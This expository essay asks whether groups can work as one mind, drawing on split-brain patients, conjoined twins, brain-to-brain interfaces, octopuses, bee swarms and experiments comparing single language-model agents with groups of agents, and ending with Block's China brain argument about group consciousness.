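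The fibres at the back mainly connect visual areas, so Bekir, Hopf and colleagues expected BT to combine what he saw on the two sides but not what he felt. Their 2025 paper, *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, compared him with three patients, NR, TJ and LJ, whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. The table shows how many answers each patient got right. The first, third and fifth rows show tests in which information had to cross between the hemispheres.

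| Test | BT | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers are visible on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | not tested |
| The same, on the right | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| Feel a touch on one hand, show the place on the other | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Feel a touch and show the place on the same hand | 10 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 26 of 26 | 3 of 4 |
| Name an unseen object in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |
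| The same, in the right hand | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |

BT did as well when information had to cross between the hemispheres as when it did not. He also copied patterns with coloured blocks and followed spoken instructions equally well with either hand. TJ could not do either task properly with one of her hands, but NR managed both tasks.

Some of these comparisons are weak. BT passed and NR failed the test of naming objects in the left hand, but their scores differed by only one answer. The touch test is more convincing, because all three other patients did badly on it and TJ had 30 attempts.

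Brain scans gave a similar result. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues measured how closely activity in different regions rose and fell together while patients rested. They compared six patients with 100 healthy adults, Petrova (2025) reports in *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication*. The four patients with a complete cut had lost much of the coordination between their hemispheres. In the other two it looked almost normal, although one had only about 62 per cent of the corpus callosum left and BT had about 10 per cent.

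These results favour the scale view. If a group lacks only bandwidth, its score should level off at the single mind's as bandwidth increases, and BT's scores fit that pattern. They also suggest that the curve levels off at 10 per cent of the normal connection or less, so two halves may need far less than a full corpus callosum to work as one.

But even 10 per cent of a corpus callosum can carry a great deal of information. If the fibres are evenly spread, BT has about 20 million of them. At one bit per second per fibre, the rate assumed earlier, they would carry about half a million times as much information as speech. Even at a thousandth of that rate, they would carry about 500 times as much as speech.

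The tests were also easy. Saying which of five fingers was touched takes about 2.3 bits of information. Two people talking on the telephone could pass every test in the table, so we cannot tell from BT's near-perfect scores whether a centimetre of fibres would be enough for a task that requires the hemispheres to exchange millions of bits. The scans suggest that his hemispheres are well coordinated, but two regions can be active at the same times without exchanging much information.

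We also don't know what happens between no fibres and BT's 10 per cent. Bekir and colleagues suggest a threshold, and mention a patient, JKN, who had some of the usual problems and may have had a smaller remnant. But a steep, smooth curve would fit the same few cases.

Time may matter as much as the number of fibres. Other patients with similar remnants had problems when researchers tested them two to six months after surgery, but BT was tested about six years after his. Miller suspects that BT's brain rerouted signals through the remaining fibres. People born without a corpus callosum often have none of the usual problems either, and in some of them unusual bundles of fibres connect the hemispheres elsewhere. If rerouting explains BT's results, the remaining fibres were not enough until his brain had adapted to use them.

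The patients with complete cuts support this. At Pinto's one bit per second, a hemisphere could pass on a number from one to five in about three seconds, yet NR usually failed to name the number of fingers on his left. An experiment by MacKay and MacKay shows how much a good procedure can help. They showed a digit to a patient's right hemisphere and trained him to guess aloud while his left hand pointed up for "higher" or down for "lower". Someone who always guesses near the middle of the remaining range needs at most four guesses to find one of ten digits. The patient found the digit this way, although de Haan and colleagues point out that he may have known it all along and had trouble saying it.

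BT's hemispheres had another advantage over any two people because they had been fully connected for his first 22 years and had presumably learned to represent things in compatible ways. Bostrom's objection to linking brains was that strangers' brains lack such a common code.

### Joining brains

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in Vancouver in 2006, probably come closest to being two people who share a code from birth. The twins are joined at the head, and a bridge of tissue connects their thalami, the structures that relay most sensory signals to the rest of the brain. Susan Dominus reported in the *New York Times Magazine* in 2011 that Krista liked ketchup and Tatiana did not, and that Tatiana would try to scrape it off her own tongue when only Krista was eating it. Their family says that each can sometimes see what the other is looking at.

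Most of the evidence consists of stories like these. A neurosurgeon, Douglas Cochrane, once covered one twin's eyes, flashed a light at the other's, and recorded a response from the brain of the twin whose eyes were covered. He did not publish the result, and such scalp recordings are imprecise, especially when the two heads are touching. A better test would be to show one twin a randomly chosen picture and ask the other to name it. The experimenters would still have to rule out whispers and small movements, as they do with split-brain patients.

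If the stories are right, some information passes between the twins without speech or gesture. They are still two girls with different tastes, who talk to each other and sometimes quarrel. This doesn't count against the scale view, because nobody knows how much information the bridge carries, and it may carry far less than BT's centimetre of fibres. It is also not known whether the bridge helps the twins solve problems.

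Artificial links carry very little so far. Jiang, Stocco and colleagues (2018), in *BrainNet*, connected people in groups of three to play a simplified version of Tetris. In each round, one player, the Receiver, had to decide whether to turn a block upside down so that it would fill a gap. The Receiver could not see the gap. Two Senders in other rooms could see it, and could communicate only through the equipment:

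1. Each Sender looked at one of two lights, flashing 17 times a second for "rotate" or 15 times for "do not rotate". The visual part of the brain responds at the same rate as the light, and electrodes on the scalp picked up which rate was stronger over about ten seconds.
2. A magnetic coil at the back of the Receiver's head delivered one pulse for each Sender. For "rotate", the pulse was strong enough to make the Receiver see a flash of light, and otherwise it was too weak.
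3. The Receiver chose by looking at one of two flashing lights in the same way. The Senders then saw the result and could send a correction in a second round.

Five groups played 16 trials each and made the right choice 81 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The experimenters reversed one Sender's advice in 10 of the 16 trials to see whether Receivers could learn whom to trust. If the Receiver had picked a side at random whenever the Senders disagreed, and everything else had worked perfectly, the group would have been right in about 11 trials. The groups averaged 13, and Receivers followed the reliable Sender more closely as the session went on.

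The link was extremely slow. Each Sender sent one bit per round, and a round took at least 28 seconds because the two pulses had to be eight seconds apart for safety and each choice took ten seconds to read. That is at most 0.07 bits per second, and speech is more than 500 times as fast. Because of noise, a reliable Sender's signal gave only about a third of a bit of information about the Receiver's choice.

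Jiang and colleagues expect the system to work with many more Senders. But if the pulses still had to arrive one at a time, a hundred Senders would need more than 13 minutes to deliver one bit each. A faster version would still have the problem that Zheng and Meister describe, since the Senders finished thinking before they sent anything and could have sent the same decisions by telephone. So we can't learn from BrainNet what would happen if one brain received another's half-formed thoughts.

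Animal experiments have gone further by using implanted electrodes. Three monkeys jointly moved a virtual arm, and a group of rats with linked brains solved problems that included a simple weather forecast. The rats did not know what the task was or that they were working together, so their role was more like a neuron's than a colleague's. *Toward 6G-enabled Brain Computer Interfaces* (2026) still describes an "Internet of Brains" for people as a theory that might one day become practical with faster networks.

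### An octopus's arms

An octopus has about 500 million neurons, and roughly two thirds of them are in its arms, some 40 million in each. The bundles of fibres between the arms and the brain are thin for so many neurons, and each arm controls much of its own movement. Germán Sumbre and colleagues found in 2001 that an arm disconnected from the brain still extended almost normally when they stimulated its nerve.

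Local control saves the brain a lot of communication. A human arm bends at only a few joints, but an octopus's can bend anywhere along its length, so a brain that controlled every muscle would have to send it detailed instructions constantly. If the arm's own nerves can control how it extends, the brain only has to signal when and in which direction. Similarly, a firm's head office can tell a branch to open on Sundays without specifying which staff will work.

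An octopus's arms do not act entirely on their own. In a 2011 experiment by Tamar Gutnick and colleagues, octopuses learned to guide a single arm through a transparent maze to food that they could see but the arm could not feel. The information came from the eyes, so the brain must have been steering the arm.

An octopus is therefore hard to classify. Its arms can feel, grip and reach without help from the brain, but nobody has shown that an arm can solve unfamiliar problems alone, as an engineer or half of a human brain can. By the definitions used here, an octopus is a single mind rather than a collective of eight arms. Its anatomy shows that a single mind does not need most of its neurons in one place, provided that its distant parts can do routine work without direction from the brain.

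### A swarm that chooses a nest

Honeybees are a clearer case of a collective making one decision. When a colony outgrows its hive, a swarm of about 10,000 bees hangs from a branch while a few hundred scouts look for a new home. A scout that finds a good hole in a tree returns and performs a *waggle dance*, which shows other scouts where the hole is. They may then visit it and dance too. When enough scouts have gathered at one site, the swarm prepares to leave. Few scouts visit more than one site, so hardly any of them can compare the options.

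Scouts also discourage each other with *stop signals*. A scout gives one by butting a dancer with her head while making a short beep. *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size* explains that, among bees looking for food, one stop signal usually causes only a brief pause, but many together reduce recruitment. In 2012 Thomas Seeley and colleagues offered swarms two identical nest boxes and painted the scouts at each box a different colour. Dancers for one box received stop signals mainly from scouts that had visited the other.

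Groups of neurons seem to inhibit each other in a similar way when a brain chooses between two options. Suppose a monkey has to decide whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. Some neurons become more active as evidence for "left" arrives, and others as evidence for "right" does. In a standard model, y₁ and y₂ are the activity of the two groups, and they change as follows:

rate of change of y₁ = I₁ − k y₁ − w y₂ + noise

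rate of change of y₂ = I₂ − k y₂ − w y₁ + noise

Here I₁ and I₂ are the incoming evidence, k is how quickly activity fades, and w is how strongly each group inhibits the other. The first group to reach a set level wins. The same equations roughly describe a swarm:

| In the model | In a brain | In a swarm |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ and y₂ | activity of two groups of neurons | number of scouts supporting each site |
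| I₁ and I₂ | signals from the eyes | scouts discovering or joining each site |
| k | activity fading | scouts losing interest |
| w | inhibition between the groups | stop signals |
| level needed to win | a certain rate of firing | enough scouts at one site |

Subtracting the second equation from the first shows why inhibition helps. If x is the first option's lead, y₁ − y₂, then

rate of change of x = (I₁ − I₂) − (k − w)x + noise

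When w equals k, the middle term disappears and the lead adds up the difference in evidence. Suppose I₁ is 6, I₂ is 5 and k is 1. Without noise, if w is also 1, the lead grows by 1 every second for as long as both groups remain active. If w is only 0.5, old evidence fades too quickly for the lead to exceed 2. If w is 1.5, any lead adds to its own growth, so the second option will win if early noise puts it more than 2 ahead, even though the evidence favours the first.

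Adding up the difference in evidence between two options is the fastest way, on average, to choose between them at a given error rate, provided the evidence is equally reliable throughout. In 2009 James Marshall and colleagues compared models of brains with models of ants and bees choosing nests, and showed that a colony could come close to this rule if scouts switched directly from one site to the other. No single neuron or bee has to keep track of both totals, because the comparison comes from the way the two sides suppress each other.

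A swarm is not an exact copy of the neural model, because scouts recruit others from a limited supply. In the kind of model that *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making* analyses, let a and b be the shares of scouts supporting two equally good sites, u the share supporting neither, v the value of each site and σ the strength of the stop signals:

rate of change of a = vu + vau − a/v − σab

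The four terms stand for discovery, recruitment by dancing, loss of interest and stop signals. The equation for b is the same with a and b swapped. Subtracting them gives (vu − 1/v)(a − b), so a small lead grows only if u is greater than 1/v². Stop signals cancel out of the difference, but they help by returning scouts to the undecided group, which makes u larger. Solving for the balance point shows that a tie breaks when

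σ > 4v³ / (v² − 1)²

For the swarm to settle on one of two equal sites, σ must exceed about 3.6 if both have value 2, but only about 1.7 if both have value 3. If σ is 2, the swarm will stay undecided between two mediocre sites, which gives scouts time to find a better one, but it will settle on one of two good sites. It does this without any bee knowing how good both sites are.

A group's behaviour also depends on which members stop which others. *Social inhibition maintains adaptivity and consensus of honeybees foraging in dynamic environments* compares four rules in a model of a colony choosing between two feeders. Under one rule, bees stop others that use the same feeder, and under another they stop only those that use the other feeder. As those who stress organisation would expect, the choice of rule strongly affects how well the colony adapts when the feeders change, even with the same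 bees and feeders.

A swarm takes hours or days over a choice that a brain might make in under a second. For this one kind of choice, the difference in speed is one of degree, because multiplying every rate in the neural model by 100,000, including the noise, would make the decision that much faster without changing its accuracy.

But the model covers only the last stage of a decision, after something has identified the options and turned each into a stream of evidence. Scouts have evolved to judge holes in trees by features such as their size and the width of the entrance. They can't judge bridges, so the swarm could not use the same method to choose between two bridge designs.

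A bee has about a million neurons, so a swarm of 10,000 has about 10 billion, more than the 6 billion or so in a rhesus monkey's brain. A monkey can learn to base its choices on unfamiliar shapes, sounds or numbers of dots, and can use the result of one choice in making the next. Nobody has taught a swarm to do anything similar, although swarms and monkey brains use much the same rule for choosing between two options.

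## Language models alone and in groups

A bee swarm and a monkey's brain differ in so many ways that nobody can say which difference keeps the swarm from learning new tasks. Language models allow a cleaner comparison because a researcher can give a problem to one copy of a model, or to several copies that exchange messages, and keep everything else the same, including what each copy learned in training and the total computation used.

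Researchers call each running copy of a language model an *agent*. They usually measure its work in *tokens*, the words and parts of words it reads and writes. An agent's *context* is the text it can consult at a given moment, such as its instructions, the question and its own notes. An agent working alone has all its notes in one context, but agents in a group have separate contexts, so one agent's reasoning reaches another only if a message contains it.

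Comparing a group of agents with a single agent is fair only if both use the same amount of computation. When five agents each answer a question, read the others' answers and then answer again, the model runs ten times. If they beat one agent that answered once, the reason may be the discussion or just the extra attempts.

### The data processing argument

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that one agent will usually do at least as well as a group with the same number of tokens to think with. They rely on *mutual information*, written I(Y;X), which measures how much a clue X reduces uncertainty about an answer Y. For example, a clue that narrows eight equally likely suspects down to two provides two bits. The argument has four steps:

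1. A single agent works from the full context C, which includes the question and all the reasoning so far.
2. In a group, an agent turns C into a message M, and its colleague works from M.
3. Everything in M came from C or from random choices that have nothing to do with the answer. So I(Y;C) is at least as large as I(Y;M), a result known as the *data processing inequality*.
4. The best possible guess from M is therefore no more accurate, on average, than the best possible guess from C.

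The last step is easy to check. Suppose a detective has a complete case file and sends a colleague a summary. The detective can work out whatever the colleague can by reasoning from the summary alone, and can also go back to the file.

The theorem is about the best possible guesses, which real agents rarely make. Cole spent three years of Sundays factorising 2^67 − 1. The number already determined its factors, so in this sense his work added computation but no information. Similarly, a model writes its notes from the question, so they contain no more information about the answer than the question does, yet models often answer better after writing them. If notes can help in this way, so can messages from another agent, and the theorem does not show which helps more.

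Tran and Kiela discuss a related limit, which is that a model may overlook a fact buried in a long text and so effectively work from a damaged version of C. By the theorem, M is no more informative than C, but it may be more informative than the damaged version. Another agent that picks out the few relevant sentences could therefore improve the result.

The argument also assumes that one agent has all the evidence. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a single-author preprint, gives the exact condition under which messages can add information. The members' private evidence, taken together, must reveal something about the answer that their shared evidence does not. Suppose three agents each see a different coin, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. One or two coins reveal nothing about the answer, but all three determine it.

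This condition nearly always holds in firms, where an engineer who remembers a faulty valve, for example, has evidence that her colleagues lack. The data processing argument then shows only that the firm would do best if one person could know and use everything its employees know. Newell had already pointed out that people cannot share that much knowledge.

### One agent against five kinds of group

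Tran and Kiela tested four models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 families. The questions came from two collections, FRAMES and MuSiQue, and each question required several facts. One might ask which river runs through the town where a film's director was born. The budget covered *thinking tokens*, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, but not the prompts or the answers.

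They compared a single agent with five kinds of group:

- *Sequence*: a planner divides the question into steps, and the agent for each step passes its result to the next.
- *Subtasks*: agents work on separate parts of the question at the same time.
- *Roles*: two solvers, a fact-finder and a sceptic all consider the whole question.
- *Debate*: two agents answer, then criticise each other's answers.
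- *Ensemble*: several agents answer independently, and a judge picks one answer.

In the first four groups, another agent combined the results or chose between them. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers across all models and questions.

| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Sequence | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
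| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

With budgets of 500 tokens or more, the single agent had the highest average. At 10,000 tokens, three of the groups almost matched it, but they used far more tokens because the single agent usually stopped well below the budget. With Qwen3 on FRAMES, the single agent used about 1,300 of its 10,000 tokens and got 26.3 per cent right. The ensemble got the same score with about 5,600 tokens, and the debate got 24.0 per cent with about 4,100.

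At 100 tokens, most of the groups did better than the single agent. Nearly all of this reversal comes from the Gemini models. Their sequence led the single agent by about 13 points on average, compared with about 2 points for the other models. Google treats the budget setting for the Gemini models as a guide, not a strict limit. On MuSiQue with a setting of 100, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced about 124 words of visible reasoning alone and 469 as a sequence. The group may have won because it did more thinking than its budget allowed.

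The clearest exception at larger budgets is Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, where debate beat the ordinary single agent at every budget. At 5,000 tokens, for example, debate scored 47.0 per cent and the single agent 41.9 per cent. When Tran and Kiela prompted the single agent to consider several interpretations of the question before answering, its score rose to 45.5 per cent, which closed most of the gap with debate.

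The theory suggests that groups lose information when they pass messages, but this explains only part of their failures. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, the single agent correctly answered 124 MuSiQue questions that the sequence got wrong, and the sequence correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. The correct answer appeared in the sequence's reasoning and was then lost in 23 of the 124 cases, and never appeared in the other 101. A message may have dropped a fact needed to reach the answer, but Tran and Kiela also found that the sequence considered about twice as many names as the single agent and tended to drift from the question.

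They then damaged Qwen3's reasoning before it gave its answer, to test the prediction that groups do better when a single agent cannot use its context properly. The single agent still did better when 30 per cent of the tokens were replaced with random ones, but at 70 per cent the sequence did clearly better. The sequence also did better when 70 per cent of the words were blanked out, but not when words were deleted or irrelevant sentences were added. A sequence therefore seems to cope better than a single agent when its members' notes contain a lot of misleading text, perhaps because each member has a chance to filter out mistakes.

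Answering these questions requires one fact after another, and the agents had no tools, so groups could gain little from dividing the work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) tested agents with tools on more varied tasks. In financial analysis, where agents can look into revenue, costs and competitors at the same time, a group with a coordinator scored about 81 per cent higher than a single agent. On a planning task based on the game Minecraft, where each step changes the materials available for the next, every kind of group scored 39 to 70 per cent lower than a single agent.

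The budgets in that study were only roughly equal. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes that they were matched by the maximum number of rounds of work, and that the gains stopped once a single agent could solve about 45 per cent of the problems. But a difference in budget would not explain why the same kinds of group gained on one task and lost on another. The structure of the task must have mattered, as one would expect if some work has to be done in sequence.

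### Discussion compared with voting

A group can also make independent attempts at a question and vote on the answer, without any discussion. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed results that Choi and colleagues had published for 14 combinations of model and test. On average, a single attempt was right 67.0 per cent of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5 per cent, and a vote of five attempts 74.7 per cent.

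After the debate, the group was right 4.5 points more often than a single attempt. But a vote on the five separate answers the debaters wrote at the start would have been right about three points more often still, so the gain over a single attempt is not evidence that discussion helped.

The same pattern appears in other studies. *PACE* covers nine of them and includes 123 comparisons in which a group beat a model's single most likely answer. In 53 of these, the group's advantage disappeared when it was compared with a set of independent attempts instead. In the other 70 the advantage remained, though the groups may have used more tokens.

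Even a vote of five has a much smaller budget than a debate among five, because debaters have to read each other's answers. Suppose K agents answer in T rounds, and in every round after the first, each reads the others' latest answers. Let r be the answer's share of the tokens in one independent attempt, with the prompt making up the rest. The debate then uses as many tokens as this number of independent attempts:

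KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, this is 10 + 10 = 20, so a fair comparison would be a vote of 20. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, with one openly available model and a set of multiple-choice exam questions, debate scored 1.5 points lower than a vote that used the same number of tokens.

A simple model shows how discussion can help some groups and harm others. Suppose that in each round an agent with a wrong answer has a chance a of switching to the right one, and an agent with the right answer has a chance b of switching to a wrong one. If a share p of the agents start out right, the share changes by (1 − p)a − pb. This is zero when

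p = a / (a + b)

If a is 30 per cent and b is 10 per cent, the balance point is 75 per cent. A group that starts at 60 per cent rises to 66 after one round, while a group that starts at 85 falls to 81. More rounds bring both closer to 75. This could be why stronger models gain less from working in groups, since they are more likely to start above the balance point. But this calculation keeps a and b fixed however many other agents disagree with an agent. In real discussions, a lone dissenter is probably under more pressure to switch than an agent in an evenly divided group.

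### Two agents with half the facts each

In most of these debates, every agent had the same question and evidence. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, instead gave each of two agents only half of a problem. They tested 11 models from seven providers on 32 kinds of task, such as finding a route through a maze, answering questions about a family tree and scheduling meetings. They chose tasks at which a single agent with all the information would usually succeed.

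Two copies of a model, each given half of a problem, scored about 28 per cent lower on average than one copy given the whole problem. When one agent received both halves separately, in the same form as the pair had, it kept between 93 and 99 per cent of its score on the complete problem. So at least 80 per cent of the pair's loss came from having to combine the halves through conversation.

Limited bandwidth cannot explain this. One of the mazes has 49 squares, each of which is a wall, an open square, the start or the goal. Each square takes two bits to describe, so the whole maze takes about 100 bits. An agent could have described its half in one message. The pairs could exchange up to 50 messages, and only about 4 per cent of conversations reached that limit.

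In one transcript of a conversation between copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an agent swapped the rows and columns of its street map, so it reported walls that didn't exist. Its partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls, and they agreed on a route based on the wrong map. In another transcript, between copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one agent proposed moving a single square to the right, and the other agreed and ended the conversation before they had solved the maze.

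Sun and colleagues trace most failures to four faults: stating facts that neither agent had, not asking for missing ones, not combining the two halves before answering, and accepting an answer without checking it. When they added instructions against all four, the pairs recovered about 38 per cent of the loss, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The average conversation fell from 18.2 to 15.9 turns, though its messages were longer. This is evidence for the organisational view, because only the rules of conversation changed, not the models or the channel.

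More capable models lost less by working in pairs. The weakest lost about half their score, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better in pairs than alone on scheduling and similar problems. Every model lost most on spatial tasks, where one wrong step can spoil the rest of a route. When a strong model worked with a much weaker one, the pair's relative loss was usually smaller than the average of the two models' losses when each worked with a copy of itself.

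These results measure how much a group would gain if one agent could see everything, which is impossible in a firm whose knowledge is spread over a thousand people. They do not show that a group is worse than one of its members in the same position, because an agent with only half of a maze cannot solve it alone.

Models also have trouble with hidden profiles, where each member's own facts point to the wrong choice. In an experiment in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's *PACE*, agents with different facts debated which of four options was best. They did worse than random guessing, and worse than when the experimenter replaced the content of their messages with unrelated material. Exchanging real evidence made these agents less accurate, and a better communication channel would not have prevented that.

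### A threshold for large groups

Unlike an agent in a pair, an agent in a large group cannot read every message. If an agent has room for 200,000 tokens and each report takes 1,000, it can read at most 200 reports. A larger group needs layers, in which some agents summarise other agents' reports and pass the summaries upwards. The model in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* predicts when adding layers makes such a group more accurate and when it makes the group worse.

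Suppose the question has two possible answers. An agent's *edge* is its chance of being right minus its chance of being wrong, so an agent that is right 52 per cent of the time has an edge of 0.04. At each layer, an agent receives three answers and passes on the majority's choice. If the three answers are independent and each comes from an agent with edge u, the majority's edge is (3u − u³)/2. When u is small, this is about 1.5u, so one layer would raise an edge of 0.04 to about 0.06.

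Two things reduce this gain. The first is unreliable messages. If a receiver misreads 5 per cent of them, the edge is multiplied by 1 − 2 × 0.05, or 0.9. Call this number γ. The second is shared mistakes. If, with probability ρ, all three agents give the same answer for the same reason, the vote gains nothing in those cases. The edge is then multiplied at each layer by about

α = γ(ρ + 1.5(1 − ρ))

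The threshold is α = 1. If γ is 0.9 and ρ is 0.2, α is 1.26 and the edge grows. Starting from agents that are right 52 per cent of the time, five layers (243 agents at the bottom) reach about 56 per cent and ten layers (59,049 agents) reach about 69 per cent. With more layers, accuracy levels off at about 97 per cent. If γ stays at 0.9 but ρ is 0.8, α is 0.99. Each layer then brings the group slightly closer to guessing, so adding members makes it less accurate.

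Beating a single agent with the same budget is harder. Suppose that giving one agent B times as many tokens multiplies its edge by B^β. In the growing phase, multiplying the number of agents at the bottom by three multiplies the group's edge by α, so the group's edge grows as the number of agents to the power s, where

s = log α / log 3

The group can win only if s is greater than β. In the example with α = 1.26, s is about 0.21, so doubling the number of agents raises the edge by about 16 per cent. If doubling one agent's budget raises its edge by more than that, giving the tokens to the one agent works better. Perfect messages and fully independent errors would raise s only to 0.37. Letting each agent combine more than three answers also raises s, but it always stays below 0.5. In this model, a layered vote therefore never overtakes a single agent whose edge keeps growing at least as fast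 as the square root of its budget.

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* also proves that layers have no advantage if one agent can read everything. Whatever reaches the top of the hierarchy comes from the reports at the bottom, so by the data processing inequality, an ideal reader of all the reports would do at least as well. On this account, organisations need hierarchies because each member can take in only a limited amount of information.

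The threshold supports the scale view in one respect, because longer messages can raise γ until α exceeds 1. But crossing the threshold only makes a group better at answering a yes-or-no question. The evidence for the model comes from simulations that follow its assumptions, not from teams of language models. The model also assumes that shared mistakes arise independently in each small group. If all 59,049 agents are copies with the same false belief, every group will make the same mistake, and adding layers will not correct it.

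### Passing internal states instead of words

All these groups communicated in text, which limits how much even a language model can convey. If a model chooses each token from a list of 131,072, a token carries at most 17 bits. To choose it, the model calculates thousands of numbers at each layer. If there are 4,096 of them at 16 bits each, the layer's state takes up 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as many as the token. Some of that is redundant, but it includes alternatives that the model evaluated and did not write down. By exchanging these states instead of text, models can share something closer to half-formed thoughts than to the finished decisions that were all BrainNet's players could send each other.

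The usual way to do this is to share a *key-value cache*. As a model reads a text, it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token at each layer. The keys let it find earlier tokens that matter for the current one, and the values contain the information it uses from them. An agent that receives another agent's cache can use that agent's reading of a document without reading the document itself.

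Different models store their caches in different formats. In *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), Tianyu Fu and colleagues trained a small network to translate one model's cache into another's format and merge the two caches. The receiving model was about 3 to 5 per cent more accurate than when the models exchanged text, and took about half as long. Copies of one model need no translation. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes LatentMAS, a system in which an agent reasons by feeding its last internal state back in as its next input, without choosing a word, and then passes its whole cache to the next agent. Groups using LatentMAS were a few per cent more accurate than the same groups using text, and they wrote at least 70 per cent fewer tokens.

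Both systems also beat single models, but the comparisons did not match the total computation used. Cache-to-Cache runs two models, so it uses more computation than either would alone. In LatentMAS, the wordless steps require computation but do not count as tokens. A single agent with the same total computation might have done as well.

*Route, Communicate, and Reason* (Ghosh and Chakraborty, 2026) reports the largest gain over a single model. Its system, GRADE, contains several small expert models. A small adapter converts each expert's result into a list of numbers in a common format. The system learns which experts to use and which of them should receive each other's results, and another network combines the results into an answer. With about 17 billion parameters active per question, GRADE scored 78.2 per cent on difficult exam questions. A single model with 72 billion parameters scored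 67.3 per cent, and a majority vote of four small models scored 62.1 per cent.

The comparison does not control for tokens or training. GRADE's connections were trained with rewards for correct answers, whereas the large model was a standard release, so the extra training may account for much of the gain. On a set of mathematics competition problems, another trained group, with 28 billion active parameters, scored slightly higher than GRADE. GRADE's experts also finish their own work before they exchange anything, so the system is closer to a committee that combines its members' reports well than to several minds sharing one train of thought.

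GRADE is more informative about Bostrom's objection that no two brains represent ideas in the same way. When Ghosh and Chakraborty replaced one expert without adjusting the connections, accuracy fell from 78.2 to 60.1 per cent. When they replaced an expert with one from a different model family and used 64 sample questions to adjust its connection, accuracy fell only to 71.8 per cent, then rose to 77.9 after ten batches of questions. The lack of a common format is an obstacle for these models, but a small amount of adjustment largely removes it.

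A wide enough channel between copies of one model can remove the boundary between agents. If an agent passes on its entire cache, the next agent has everything the first had. A chain of such agents does almost the same calculations as a single agent given a series of new instructions. M then contains everything in C, and the data processing argument no longer favours the single agent. In this case, Bostrom's suggestion that a collective could become one intellect by integrating more closely is nearly true by definition.

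The harder case is a group whose members know different things and work at the same time. Researchers could test it by giving two copies of a model the split problems from *The Collaboration Tax* and letting them exchange text, then parts of their caches, then complete caches. They would keep total computation fixed and compare each pair with one agent that had both halves. Since one agent that received the halves separately did almost as well as one with the complete problem, a pair with complete caches would probably come close too. But the pairs that used text also had room to send everything, so if sharing caches closed the gap, the reason might be that the agents no longer had to decide what to mention.

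### From copies of a model to people

Copies of a model tend to share their mistakes, so a second copy usually adds less than a second person would. People who work together also have private evidence, which most of the debating agents lacked. For both reasons, experiments with copies probably underestimate what people gain from working in groups.

An agent can read a colleague's 1,000-token report in about a second, while a person needs about three minutes. Copies of a model also share a format for their internal states, which people do not. So even if two copies could merge by sharing caches, it would not follow that two people could merge through a cable between their brains.

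Equal total budgets may also be the wrong standard for people. An experimenter can give one agent 10,000 tokens or ten agents 1,000 each, but a firm cannot give one engineer the working hours of a thousand. If a rocket has to be ready in five years, the firm can have either five years of one engineer's work or five years of a thousand engineers' work. By that standard, the debating agents in Choi and colleagues' experiments beat the single agent by 71.5 to 67.0 per cent, although they would have done better still by voting.

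Groups of language models and groups of people fail in similar ways when they have to combine what their members know. Stasser and Titus's students had time to mention every fact about the candidates, and Sun's agents had room to describe the whole maze, but both often left out important information. This similarity may not reflect a general law about groups, because language models learned to converse from human writing and may have picked up the habit of agreeing too soon from that writing.

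## Experience: could a collective be conscious?

All the experiments described so far tested what a system could do. A group might pass every such test without feeling anything.

In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2018) separates two things that people call consciousness. *Awareness* means having information and being able to use and report it. The FBI, for example, is aware of a fact if it holds an explicit belief about the fact and its members can retrieve that belief. A university can even fall asleep during the holidays, when its offices close, its servers send automatic replies, and it responds only to emergencies such as a scandal in the press. List, who argued together with Pettit that groups can be agents, thinks that groups literally have awareness. *Experience* is what it feels like to see red or to be in pain, and List doubts that groups have any. From here on, "conscious"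 refers to experience.

### Block's nation

The best-known argument about group experience began as an objection to *functionalism*, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does. On this view, pain is whatever state results from injury and makes a creature cry out and pull away. Functionalism is attractive because it allows creatures without brains to have minds.

Block (1978), in *The China Brain*, imagines a body like yours with a hollow head full of little men. Lights show them what the senses detect, buttons move the body, and a card on the wall shows the system's current state. One man's only task is to wait until the card shows G and light 17 comes on, then press button 191 and change the card to M. With enough men following such rules, the body behaves exactly as you would. Block then replaces the men with the billion people of China, who run a human body by remote control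 for an hour, communicating by two-way radio and reading the system's current state from satellites.

If functionalism is true, the nation has your mental states during that hour, including any pain you would feel. Block thinks this is absurd. He concludes that functionalism counts too many things as minds, and that its supporters must give an independent reason to believe it.

He rejects the objection that the nation would be too slow. We might meet intelligent beings who seemed motionless until we watched them in time-lapse films, and we would not deny them minds for that reason.

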